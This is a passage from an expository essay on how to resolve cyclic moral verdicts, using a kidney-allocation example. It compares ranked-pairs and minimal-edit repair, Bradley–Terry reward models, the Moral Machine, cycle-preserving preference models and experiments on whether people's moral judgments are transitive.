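| A over B | 1 | locks in |

A over C and C over D already put A above D, so the method discards D over A, and the final ranking is A, B, C, D. If D over A had won by 13 votes instead of 7, the method would have locked it in first and produced B, D, A, C, the ranking that no order of the judge's principles can yield.

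A lone judge has no margins by which to order his verdicts. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) notes that ranked pairs usually needs a tie-break to order verdicts of equal weight. Different tie-breaks turn the kidney judge's six verdicts into five different rankings, and each of the four patients comes first in at least one of them. *Split Cycle* (2020) counts a candidate as a ranked-pairs winner if some tie-break puts that candidate first, so all four patients win by that definition. Ranking the principles gives the judge a reason for choosing a tie-break.

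Aazami and Bray also show that ranked pairs belongs to the same family as the methods that count or add up disagreements. Suppose a ranking pays a penalty for each majority it contradicts, equal to the margin m raised to some power p:

total penalty = m₁^p + m₂^p + m₃^p + …

As p approaches zero, the penalty for contradicting a majority approaches one point whatever its margin, and the best ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest majorities. At p = 1, the best ranking is the Kemeny ranking. When p is large enough, the penalty for each margin exceeds the total for all smaller margins, so no number of narrow majorities can outweigh a wide one. Aazami and Bray prove that the best ranking is then the one from ranked pairs, if there are no ties and all the margins differ. In their election, cubing the margins is enough, because the cube of the largest margin, 11, is 1,331, and the cubes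 of the other five add up to 1,225.

Principled repair fits this pattern too. Give D over A a weight of 100, each verdict about locality 10 and each verdict about waiting time 1, and the ranking with the smallest total weight of reversals is B, C, D, A. Swap the weights of locality and waiting time, and it is D, A, B, C. In cases like this one, principled repair is a minimal edit with very steep weights, and the steepness protects D over A from a crowd of bystanders. If D over A had a weight of 10 and every other verdict a weight of 1, it would survive nine bystanders but not eleven. What separates the two repairs is mainly where the weights come from. (They can also part ways when a principle's own verdicts conflict. Medina and colleagues then leave out both, while a weighted count would report a tie.)

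### Principles that settle many pairs at once

Counting arrows has another problem when a single principle produces many of them. In *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) study groups whose members state general preferences about features of the options instead of comparing the options themselves. In a debate about a new airport, for example, business travellers might want it near the city and residents might want it far away. Each statement produces an arrow for every pair of options it applies to. Removing the fewest arrows can then leave a graph that no selection of the original statements would produce.

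Their example has two features with two values each. In kidney terms, a patient could be local or distant and have a long or a short wait. Five statements from the members of a committee might then be:

| Statement | Arrows |
|---|---|
| 1. Long wait before short, wherever the patients live | distant-long over distant-short, distant-long over local-short, local-long over distant-short, local-long over local-short |
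| 2. Among distant patients, long wait before short | distant-long over distant-short |
| 3. Among patients with a short wait, distant before local | distant-short over local-short |
| 4. Local before distant, if the waits are equal | local-long over distant-long, local-short over distant-short |
| 5. Short wait before long, within a region | distant-short over distant-long, local-short over local-long |

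These statements produce nine different arrows and eight cycles. At least three arrows must be removed, because statement 5 contradicts statement 1 in each region and statement 3 contradicts statement 4. There are three ways to break every cycle by removing exactly three arrows, only one of which amounts to giving up whole statements, namely 3 and 5. Rauer and colleagues describe one of the other two. It removes the arrow from local to distant among patients with a short wait but keeps the one among patients with a long wait. Both arrows come from statement 4, so the committee would have to both reject and keep that statement to get this graph.

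They therefore remove statements, and an arrow disappears only when every statement that produces it is removed. Removing the arrow for distant-long over distant-short, for instance, requires giving up both statements 1 and 2. They consider two objectives. The first is to give up the fewest statements, which here means either 3 and 5 or 4 and 5. The second is to lose the fewest arrows, which leaves only 3 and 5, because statement 4 produces two arrows and statement 3 produces one.

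Both problems are NP-complete. If every arrow has its own statement, each problem becomes the minimum feedback arc set problem, so neither can be easier than that. Rauer and colleagues solve them exactly with integer programming. Their program starts with a few cycles, finds an optimal way to break them, and checks whether any cycles remain. If so, it adds those and solves again, until none are left.

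Rauer and colleagues tested this on randomly generated preferences, combining three consistent sets of statements to imitate three people. One collection contained only statements that compare options alike in every other respect. The other also allowed statements like number 1, which hold even when some other feature differs. Giving up the fewest statements removed, on average, 1.06 times the smallest possible number of arrows in the first collection and 1.3 times in the second. Removing the fewest arrows meant giving up 1.61 and 1.56 times the smallest possible number of statements. They conclude that giving up the fewest statements is a good balance between preserving statements and preserving arrows.

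In one of their largest cases, with 468 statements and 4,024 arrows, that meant giving up 158 statements and 1,870 arrows, compared with 256 statements and 1,720 arrows under the other objective. Each calculation took less than 90 seconds, while an ordinary search for the fewest arrows, ignoring the statements, took more than 10,000 seconds on graphs of this size. One likely reason is that a single contradiction between two statements creates many similar cycles, which the ordinary search has to handle separately. Since the preferences were random, these figures are weak evidence of how much a real committee would have to give up.

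The kidney judge still has to rank his principles even if he counts statements. If each principle counts as one statement behind his six verdicts, giving up any one of the three removes every cycle, so the fewest-statements objective ties all three. The fewest-arrows objective gives up wrongdoing, because that removes only one arrow, and A gets the kidney again.

Giving up a principle altogether also seems wasteful. If the judge ranks waiting time last, Medina and colleagues' method still uses it to put B ahead of C, whereas discarding it would leave the two unranked. He can keep B over C and give up A over B without being arbitrary, because in his view waiting time decides only what the higher principles leave open.

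### Where the ranking of principles comes from

The main objection is that a ranking of principles is itself a moral judgment, and a more sweeping one than the verdicts it repairs. Whoever supplies the ranking does largely decide the outcome. But counting every verdict equally isn't neutral either. It gives the verdict for D over A the same weight as one based on a one-year difference in waiting time, and it makes the outcome depend on how many verdicts are on the list. A ranking of principles may be mistaken too, but the judge can at least see what he is committing himself to and argue about it.

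Sources of law can often be ranked. A constitution outranks ordinary legislation, and a supreme court's precedents outrank those of lower courts. The sources can still conflict. Medina and colleagues discuss a version of *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled on a city's promotion tests for firefighters. In their version, the city has three tests to choose from. One is highly relevant to the job but has racially imbalanced results. Another is only moderately relevant but has more balanced results. The third is moderately relevant and has imbalanced results, but employees have already taken it and are relying on their results. Job relevance favors the highly relevant test over the balanced one, racial balance favors the balanced test over the completed one, and the employees' reliance favors the completed test over the highly relevant one.

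Racial balance has explicit support in the Civil Rights Act, the rule about job relevance comes from interpreting the act, and judges made the rule about reliance. If legislation outranks judge-made law, reliance comes last and the highly relevant test wins. But one could argue that making employees bear such a loss amounts to taking their property, which would violate the Constitution. Reliance would then come first and racial balance second, so the balanced test would win. Both arguments are respectable, but a city has to pick one test.

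The kidney judge has no constitution to consult, so his best evidence of which principle is weakest is how he decides when two of them conflict directly. He has already put wrongdoing above locality in this way, and now only needs to compare locality with waiting time. If he would put a distant patient who has waited six years ahead of a local patient who has waited four, locality comes last and D gets the kidney. If not, waiting time comes last and B gets it.

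His answer might depend on how much longer the other patient has waited, though. He may favour the local patient when the difference is two years but not when it is twenty, and a strict ranking of principles can't represent that. He would need weights, like those the American transplant network asked its community for in 2022, so that a long enough wait could outweigh locality.

Judgments about principles could also form a cycle. Medina and colleagues think this is less likely, because a cycle requires reasons that bear on two of the things compared and not on the third, and such reasons are harder to find when the things compared are broad. There are also fewer comparisons, since twelve patients form 66 pairs and three principles form only three. Their view is plausible, but they offer no data on it. A judge could easily rank wrongdoing above locality when thinking of a drunk driver, locality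 above waiting time when thinking of his own hospital, and waiting time above wrongdoing when the wrong was slight. Sometimes it may be better not to rank the principles. Medina and colleagues note that the Talmud deliberately leaves some cycles unresolved to force the parties to compromise.

A transplant committee would have to agree on a ranking, and merging its members' rankings can go badly wrong. In *Breaking the Cycle*, Müller, Istenič Urh and colleagues (2024) study debates in which arguments attack one another, sometimes in cycles. Each member ranks the arguments in cycles, perhaps by the values those arguments appeal to, and a voting method combines the rankings. The group then deletes every attack within a cycle by a lower-ranked argument on a higher-ranked one. It accepts the arguments that face no attack and any that accepted arguments defend.

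Müller and colleagues require only that the group accept an argument if every member would accept it using their own ranking, and reject it if every member would reject it. Most standard voting methods fail both requirements. Methods that always put an option first if it beats every other option in pairwise majority votes, including Kemeny's, all fail once there are at least three members and at least four arguments on cycles, except possibly when there are exactly four members and four such arguments. All methods that award points by position, such as the Borda count, fail for some group sizes when at least four arguments lie on cycles.

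The proof suggests a simple example. A committee is considering the conclusion that D should get the kidney, which faces one objection. Three arguments, P, Q and R, each answer the objection. A fourth argument, S, attacks each of them, and each of them attacks S. One member ranks P first, another Q and another R, and all three rank S second. Each member's top-ranked argument defeats S and answers the objection, so every member accepts the conclusion. But S beats each of the other arguments by two votes to one, so it comes first in the combined ranking. It then defeats P, Q and R, which leaves the objection unanswered, so the committee rejects the conclusion even though every member accepts it.

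A simple majority vote avoids the problem when two arguments lie on cycles. With three, the group can avoid it by choosing the argument that most members rank first and breaking ties by one fixed member's ranking. For larger debates, Müller and colleagues find that the group can satisfy both requirements by adopting one member's ranking unchanged, such as the one closest on average to everyone's. A dictator's ranking would also satisfy them, so the requirements don't settle whose ranking to use. But Müller and colleagues see some sense in adopting a ranking that a member actually holds, since some arguments may share premises and a combined ranking can ignore those connections.

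## What a scoring model does with cyclic comparisons

Researchers who train a model on moral comparisons usually fit a scoring model, which gives each option a number, and rarely choose either minimal-edit or principled repair. The numbers put the options in order even when the comparisons contain a cycle, so the cycle disappears without anyone deciding which verdicts to give up.

The most common scoring model is the Bradley–Terry model. If options i and j have the scores r_i and r_j, the probability that the judge prefers i is

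P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, gives 75 per cent. When developers train a language model this way, a second network called a reward model scores each answer from its text, and those scores guide the training.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. In practice, an algorithm minimises the loss

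loss = − sum over all verdicts of log P(winner over loser).

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what this achieves when the data don't fit the model. For each pair, let p be the observed share of verdicts for i over j, and q the probability that the scores imply. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two are:

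p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The distance between p and q is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average of this distance over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. If some set of scores matches every observed share, the best fit recovers those shares. No set of scores matches cyclic verdicts, so the best fit is the nearest set of probabilities that scores can produce.

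In the nearest set, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the minimum. If every pair was compared equally often, an option with a higher score than another also has more predicted wins, since it has a better predicted chance against every third option and a better than even chance against the other. It therefore has more actual wins, so the model ranks the options by wins, which is the Borda count. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) also cite this known result in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

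In the kidney case, A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so A and B share one score, and C and D share a lower one. A therefore has an even chance against B and the same probability, q, of beating C as of beating D. A's predicted wins, 0.5 + 2q, must equal its two actual wins, so q is 0.75 and the gap between the two scores is ln 3.

| The judge's verdict | Probability under the fitted scores |
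|---|---|
| A over B | 0.50 |
| A over C | 0.75 |
| B over C | 0.75 |
| B over D | 0.75 |
| C over D | 0.50 |
| D over A | 0.25 |

This result matches neither repair. Like minimal-edit repair, it overturns the verdict for D over A, but it also ties A with B and C with D. The judge had reasons for the verdicts on those two pairs, and neither verdict was in doubt.

The fitted model also makes a contradictory judge look hesitant. The judge gave all six verdicts firmly, yet the model assigns none of them a probability above 75 per cent. If his verdicts had formed a ranking, widening the gaps between scores would always have lowered the loss, and further training would have moved the probabilities towards certainty. With a simple cycle of three options, all the scores come out equal and every verdict gets a probability of 50 per cent. Someone who looks only at the fitted model can't tell whether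 a judge was unsure or gave firm verdicts that form a cycle.

### How often each question was asked

The weighting in Pukdee and colleagues' result matters a great deal here. Suppose the data contain the verdict D over A more than once, while the other five verdicts appear once each:

| Copies of "D over A" | Order by fitted score |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B tie, then C and D tie |
| 2 | B, then A and D tie, then C |
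| 3 or 4 | B, D, A, C |
| 5 | B and D tie, then A and C tie |
| 6 or more | D, B, C, A |

The judge's opinion is the same in every row. He always puts D ahead of A, and the number of copies changes only the weight of that pair. But the kidney goes to A or B in the first row, to B in the next two and to D in the last.

With three copies, the scores are 0.53 for B, 0.26 for D, −0.26 for A and −0.53 for C. The resulting order, B, D, A, C, keeps D ahead of A and is the one that no ranking of the judge's principles can produce. With six copies, the model puts D above B and C, and A below them. This contradicts four of the six verdicts, more than either repair would, even though keeping D ahead of A requires contradicting only two. The extra copies add wins for D and losses for A, which the model can account for only by raising D's score and lowering A's, and this also changes how D and A compare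 with B and C.

Bystanders have the same effect here as in minimal-edit repair. D scores higher than A only when the data contain more copies of "D over A" than there are local patients like B and C on the list, so ten such patients would require eleven copies.

Counting repeats can be sensible, since a verdict the judge gave on six different days deserves more weight than one he gave once. But a pair can also appear often because a researcher found it interesting or somebody copied a file twice, and those repeats affect the loss just as much. Giving each pair equal weight would bring back the first row of the table, but it isn't obviously fairer, because a verdict confirmed six times would count the same as one given once.

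The way researchers put pairs together can even keep cycles out of the data. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which one source supplies the preferred answers and another, independently, supplies the rejected ones. Let g(y) be the probability that the first source produces answer y, and b(y) the probability that the second does. The data then contain "y over z" and "z over y" in the ratio

g(y) b(z) : g(z) b(y).

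This equals the ratio of g(y)/b(y) to g(z)/b(z), so log(g(y)/b(y)) serves as a score for y, and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues see this as a way to ensure that the model suits the data. It also means that a good fit to such data is weak evidence about people's judgments, because a judge who compared the same answers directly might still make cyclic comparisons.

### A ranking part and a cyclic part

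Splitting majority margins into a cyclic part and differences between scores also shows how much of a set of comparisons any scores could represent. In *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, Zwicker (1991) borrows this split from electrical engineers, who use it for the flow of current in a circuit. He notes that the split is unique. Statisticians use the same idea, called HodgeRank, for data with some pairs missing.

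Each of the kidney judge's verdicts counts as a flow of 1 from winner to loser. Each patient's best-fitting score is then their wins minus losses, divided by the number of patients, which gives 0.25 for A and B and −0.25 for C and D. The differences between these scores form the ranking part of the flow, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

| Verdict | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
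| A over B | 0 | 1 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over D | 0 | 1 |
| D over A | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the cyclic part, the flow into each patient equals the flow out. The squares of the six verdicts add up to 6, of which the ranking part contributes 1 and the cyclic part 5. By this measure, scores can represent only a sixth of what the judge said.

That sounds worse than it is, because even a perfectly consistent judge whose verdicts follow the order A, B, C, D has a ranking part of only 5 out of 6 and a cyclic part of 1. Zwicker finds a similar split for a single voter who ranks three options. The voter's preferences contain a small cyclic part and a larger ranking part that masks it. The cyclic part arises because every preference counts as 1, including the one between first and last. With evenly spaced scores, the difference between first and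 last would be twice the difference between neighbours. When many voters' preferences are added together, the ranking parts may cancel while the cyclic parts build up, producing a majority cycle.

The kidney record's cyclic part, 5 out of 6, is the largest that six verdicts on four options can have. A three-option cycle with a fourth patient above or below it has a cyclic part of 3. Both patterns need only one reversal to become a ranking, so the size of the cyclic part doesn't reliably show how many verdicts must be reversed. It also doesn't show whether the judge made a slip. One misread file could turn a consistent record with a cyclic part of 1 into the kidney record.

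When every pair has been compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores depend only on the numbers of wins, so the cyclic part of the judgments has no effect on them. For example, a second judge could reverse the first judge's cycle by putting B over A, D over B and A over D, and agree with him about the other pairs. A and B would still have two wins each, and C and D would still have one. Models trained on the two judges' comparisons would therefore have identical scores, even though the second judge thinks the drunk driver should go ahead of his victim and the first thinks the opposite.

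### Scoring patients by their features

In these calculations, each patient had a score of his own. A working system has to score patients whom nobody has compared yet, so it usually computes the score from features they share, for instance

score = w × years waited + l × (1 if local) + c × (1 if the patient caused a crash),

and learns the weights w, l and c from the comparisons.

A scoring model comes closer to principled repair because it gives a feature the same weight in every comparison. It can't count a year of waiting when comparing B with C but ignore it when comparing A with B. The model keeps the verdicts that agree with its learned weights and reverses the others. The weights also allow trade-offs between waiting and locality that a strict ranking of principles rules out.

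Suppose the hospital's records on the four patients contain waiting time and region but nothing about the crash. D's waiting time is unknown and needs a placeholder, but any value leads to the same scores because the weight on locality adjusts to it. The best fit adds about 0.55 for each year of waiting and puts C about 0.18 above D. The ranking is A, B, C, D, the same as under minimal-edit repair, and A beats D with a probability of 78 per cent. The judge's reason for putting D first isn't in the data, so the model can only treat that verdict as an error.

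Adding a column for the crash doesn't reproduce the verdict. With three weights, the model can give the four patients whatever scores fit best, so the fit returns to a tie between A and B above a tie between C and D. A year of waiting now adds ln 3 to a patient's score and causing a crash subtracts ln 3, so a drunk driver loses the equivalent of one year of waiting, whoever he is compared with. A therefore loses his lead over B, whom he never harmed, while D gains almost nothing, since A still beats him 75 per cent of the time. The judge's principle that a wrongdoer should not go before his victim depends on how two patients are related, so no feature of a single patient can express it.

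More data would not solve this problem. If most of the drunk drivers in the data are compared with strangers, the penalty will be small, and victims will lose to the drivers who injured them. If most are compared with their victims, the penalty will be large, and it will also count against the drivers when they are compared with strangers.

A learned weight measures how useful a feature is for predicting the verdicts in the data, and this may differ from how important the judge considers the underlying principle. If long-waiting patients in the data are mostly local, it is hard to infer from the verdicts whether the judge cares about waiting time or locality. A principle that the judge would never abandon may also get a modest weight because it rarely applies to the cases in the data, especially since training usually penalises large weights.

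The gap of ln 3 between A and D means predicted odds of three to one that A is chosen over D, not that A's claim is three times as strong. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) make a similar point in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* when they discuss a project by Freedman and others. The project asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of kidney patient, turned their answers into weights, and used the weights to choose between matching plans that helped equally many patients. Noothigattu and colleagues object that a patient who wins nine comparisons out of ten isn't therefore nine times as valuable to treat.

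### The Moral Machine

Noothigattu and colleagues built what is probably the best-known scoring model for moral choices. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that showed people a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should sacrifice. It included 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each.

The system described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of them were children, doctors or dogs. It learned a separate set of weights for each voter, using a model that resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a bell curve instead of the logistic formula. It then averaged all the voters' weights into a single set. In a new dilemma, the car would choose the outcome with the highest score.

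Such a system can't produce a cycle, whatever the voters said. Noothigattu and colleagues also show that its choices are stable. If the winner from a long list is also on a shorter version of that list, it still wins. This is an advantage over reversing the fewest verdicts, where removing C from the list could change how D compared with A. The bystanders still have some influence, though, because the comparisons used for training shape the weights.

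The researchers recognise that some users may have answered carelessly and inconsistently, and they expect much of this noise to cancel out when they combine the voters. That is reasonable for careless errors, but averaging also cancels out conflicts of principle. If half the voters put passengers first and the other half put pedestrians first, the average weight is zero, and the car behaves as if no voter had a preference between the two groups.

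The data could hardly have shown whether individual voters had cyclic views. A cycle requires the same options to recur in different pairs, but the site generated its dilemmas at random, thirteen to a session, so a voter rarely saw the same outcome twice. Fourteen answers are also few for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with ten features, the method chose the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) uses data from the same website and takes a group's norms as its starting assumption about each member's preferences.

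The system's headline accuracy, 98.2 per cent for choices between two options and 95.1 per cent with ten, is how often the averaged weights picked the same winner as a vote among the individual voters' models in 3,000 test cases. Averaging therefore rarely changes the winner, but these figures don't measure whether the individual models were right about the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues cite better evidence from a later project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons. The remaining tenth could be slips or conflicts that no set of weights can capture.

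### When scores exist, and what finer descriptions reveal

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model's scores can represent the majority preferences of a panel of judges among a set of answers if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. This is the same condition that applied to one judge's graph.

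A scoring model can misfit data that contain no cycle, because reproducing the order of preferences is easier than reproducing their strength. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer x to y, 60 per cent prefer y to z and 60 per cent prefer x to z. Any scores that rank x above y and y above z give the right order. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two percentages imply that 69 per cent prefer x to z, not 60. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) states the general condition that a margin of preference is a difference in reward only if margins add up along every chain.

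Liu and colleagues also show that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. They assume at least three judges, each of whom ranks the answers at random, with better answers more likely to come early. The theorem concerns the existence of at least one cycle among many answers, so scores might still be right about nearly every pair. It also assumes that each judge is consistent, so it doesn't estimate how often one person's moral verdicts are cyclic.

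Whether a model encounters a cycle depends on how finely it describes the options. Even perfect knowledge of the preferences would leave some loss. Dong and colleagues split the loss above that minimum into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the model's description merges options that the judges distinguish. The agreement cost is the loss that remains because no scores match the preferences as the model describes them.

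The kidney case shows both. If the description contains only a patient's region, A, B and C look identical. Local patients beat the distant one in two verdicts out of three, and a score gap of ln 2 fits that perfectly. The cycle is gone, and so is everything the judge said about waiting time and the crash. If the description tells all four patients apart, that information comes back and the cycle comes with it. Added up over the six verdicts, with the best scores in each case, the loss divides as follows:

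| Description | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region only | 3.99 | 0 | 3.99 |
| All four patients distinct | 0 | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Dong and colleagues prove that as descriptions become finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They tested this on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers. Both quantities changed as expected, and their total was often lowest at a medium level of detail. The researchers conclude that a richer description can make a reward model worse.

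That conclusion needs some care. A finer description can't raise the lowest possible total, because the model could always keep its old scores, and in the kidney case the total falls. An increase at high levels of detail must therefore come from how the scores were fitted or estimated, or from limits placed on them. The more solid finding is that extra detail can turn what looked like random disagreement into a visible cycle. This helps someone repairing moral judgments, since a coarse description hides the conflict that the judge ought to resolve. The finding also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

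### Models that keep the cycle

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a General Preference Model, which represents each option by a list of numbers rather than a single number and computes the preference between two options from both their lists. In the simplest version, each option has two numbers and can be drawn as a point on a clock face. An option beats whatever lies within the next six hours clockwise, most strongly at a distance of three hours.

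Placing the four patients on such a clock, with A at twelve, B at two, C at four and D at seven, preserves all six verdicts. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A because twelve o'clock is five hours after seven.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles that they built from an existing set of rated chatbot answers. They took three answers to the same question and used different criteria to decide different pairs, such as honesty for one and helpfulness for the next. The kidney judge's cycle arose similarly. Their model predicted 100 per cent of the preferences in each of four small data sets, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. They compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but no ranking can agree with more than two of the three verdicts in a three-option cycle, so the highest possible score for those models was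 about 67 per cent. The test also reused the training data with different pairs, and nobody had made these judgments. It shows that the model can store a cycle, but not whether it would predict a real judge's next verdict.

The clock cannot accommodate a fifth patient, E, whom the judge puts below the other four. E would need a position where all four lie within the previous six hours, and there is none because the cycle goes all the way round. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove the corresponding result for an option that beats every member of a cycle. Longer lists of numbers help, but for any fixed length, some cycles leave no position for such an option.

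Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the clock:

preference for i over j = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic term.

The model gives E a very low score, and the cyclic term accounts for the comparisons among the other four. The model applies Zwicker's split and learns both parts from data. Huang and colleagues report that it does better than both Bradley–Terry and the General Preference Model on a standard test of reward models, for example by 1.23 per cent with one small language model. Zhang and colleagues had reported gains on an earlier version of that test, from 74.85 to 82.29 per cent with a small model and from 90.56 to 91.90 per cent with a larger one. These tests mostly measure how well a model picks the best of several answers on ordinary tasks like chat and coding. The gains may come from the models' greater flexibility, and they are not evidence that keeping cycles improves moral predictions.

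A model that keeps all six verdicts repairs nothing, and somebody still has to decide who gets the kidney. Liu and colleagues analyse one way to decide, Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced. It trains two language models against each other, rewarding each for answers that people prefer to the other's. If one answer beats every other, both models learn to give it. Otherwise, they learn to choose at random among several.

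For the four patients, the result is a lottery in which A, B and D each have a one in three chance, because each beats one of the other two and loses to the other. C has no chance, since he loses to both A and B. Adding ten more local patients with shorter waits than B would leave these odds unchanged, because B beats each of them and everyone they beat. But if A and D were alone on the list, D would be certain to get the kidney, and adding B would cut his chance to one in three.

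## Experiments on people: how cyclic moral judgments are and how people revise them

The kidney judge's choice between reversing the fewest verdicts and ranking his principles should depend on whether his cycle comes from slips or a real conflict. Experiments on people offer some evidence about which cause is more common, although most measure something slightly different from a cycle.

### Twenty-eight people and three models

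*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, by the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence. It reports what they call the first mathematically correct test of whether moral preferences are transitive. The 28 participants compared violations of moral principles two at a time. The seven principles were authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, sanctity, care for people's physical well-being and care for their feelings. They came from moral foundations theory, which holds that people share a small set of basic moral concerns but weigh them differently.

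Wasson and colleagues, who later adapted the test for language models, used pairs such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a former general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. The first violates physical care and the second loyalty.

Seven principles make 21 pairs. There are about 2.1 million ways to give one firm verdict on each pair, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24 per cent, form a ranking without cycles. A person who answered with no ordering in mind would almost certainly produce a cycle.

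But people don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the three models describe how often a person picks each option. Let P(x over y) be the probability that a person picks x when comparing it with y.

The weak utility model requires the probability of choosing x over y to be at least one half whenever x ranks above y in the person's fixed ranking. The second model keeps the fixed ranking but allows far fewer errors. In Wasson and colleagues' version, at least nine choices in ten on every pair must follow the ranking.

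The random utility model, which lets the ranking change from choice to choice, limits the probabilities in a different way. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so an average over rankings can't agree with more than two either:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2.

With up to five options, checking this condition for every triple, in both directions, is enough. With seven, further conditions apply, and Wasson and colleagues check directly whether the probabilities are a weighted average of the 5,040 rankings.

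A person can fit either the weak utility model or the random utility model without fitting the other, as two of Wasson and colleagues' examples show:

| P(x over y) | P(y over z) | P(x over z) | Weak utility | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | fits | does not fit |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | does not fit | fits |

All 28 participants' answers were consistent with both models. The model with few errors did poorly. A Bayesian comparison, which scores models higher for narrow predictions that turn out right, favoured random utility. Wasson and colleagues report that most participants ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad.

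With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a minority with cyclic judgments. If one person in ten would fail these tests, a random sample of 28 would include no such person about 5 per cent of the time.

The two successful models also allow a great deal. Consider three imaginary judges who each compare x, y and z once a day:

| Judge | P for every pair | Days with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
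| Ranks them x, y, z one day and z, y, x the next | 0.5 | none |
| Tosses a coin for every answer | 0.5 | one in four |
| Gives a cycle one day and the opposite cycle the next | 0.5 | all |

All three fit both models, because a probability of exactly one half is compatible with any ranking and with an even mixture of opposite rankings. So a good fit doesn't show that a person's judgments are free of cycles on any given day. The participants can't all have been choosing at random, since most of them agreed about the worst and least bad violations, but they could have been much less settled about the order of the principles in between.

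Wasson and colleagues count this experiment among those that pool answers across items, which may hide more cycles. If someone gave a firm cycle with one set of vignettes and the opposite cycle with another, the pooled probabilities would all be one half, and both models would fit again.

Larger collections of such comparisons exist, but researchers have usually analysed them in a way that can't reveal cycles. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* fitted a Bradley–Terry model to British and American survey respondents' comparisons of pairs of vignettes about moral violations. The model measures how important each foundation is, assuming that a set of scores exists.

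The poor result for the model with few errors seems to me the more informative one for someone choosing a repair.

People depart from any single ranking too often for rare slips to be the whole explanation. If the random utility model is right, there may be no single ranking to recover. Suppose that before each question a judge picks one of the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y at random, with equal chance. Each answer follows a transitive ranking, yet his answers to the three pairwise questions form a cycle a third of the time. The repair with the fewest reversals would then produce a ranking that he holds only some of the time.

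### Asking the same question twice

The Overcoming Bias post that blames moral cycles on poor moral perception predicts that if people ranked random triples of options two at a time and estimated their chance of being wrong on each pair, a model of mostly transitive preferences plus error would account for the cycles. The post has no data to test this.

Asking every question twice is a good way to separate errors from real cycles. At an error rate of 13 per cent, a person with a true ranking of three options gives a cycle in about 11 per cent of single rounds, but gives the same cycle in both rounds only about 1 per cent of the time. Someone whose real verdicts form a cycle gives that cycle in both rounds about 43 per cent of the time. A repeated cycle is therefore much stronger evidence of a real cycle than a single one, if the person's errors in the two rounds are independent.

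Psychologists have done this kind of analysis mostly with gambles. *Risky decision making* concerns three gambles like these:

| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12 |
| B | 90% chance of $96, 10% of $12 |
| C | 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12 |

Of three gambles, A is the same as B except that one of its prizes is better, and B is better than C in the same way, yet many undergraduates choose C over A. If they notice that A is better than B and that B is better than C, their preferences form a cycle. A model that separates people's true preferences from their errors indicated that very few participants, if any, truly had cyclic preferences. Choices of the worse gamble also became much less common over time, and people's answers were not independent of one another. Standard random preference models assume otherwise, which is a reason for caution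 about the random utility result for moral judgments as well.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). They reanalysed data from many studies designed to produce cycles and found most of it consistent with transitive preferences.

 

They also point out that a person's usual choices can form a cycle even if each choice follows a ranking, as in the example where the person alternates among three rankings. Economists still argue about this, and some analyses of repeated choices find cycles that no model of transitive preferences with noisy choices can explain.

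All of this work is about money. Moral judgments have been studied much less in this way. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, notes that few researchers had looked closely even at whether people's moral judgments stay the same.

### Ignoring small differences

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that some people have real cycles in their preferences because they ignore small differences between gambles, much as a judge might ignore a one-year gap in waiting time.

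Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace studied a moral version, in which people choose between saving more people from a smaller harm and fewer people from a greater one. About two-fifths of their subjects used a similarity rule, saving the larger group when the harms looked similar but the group sizes did not. The researchers argue that the resulting choices don't fit any standard theory of justice.

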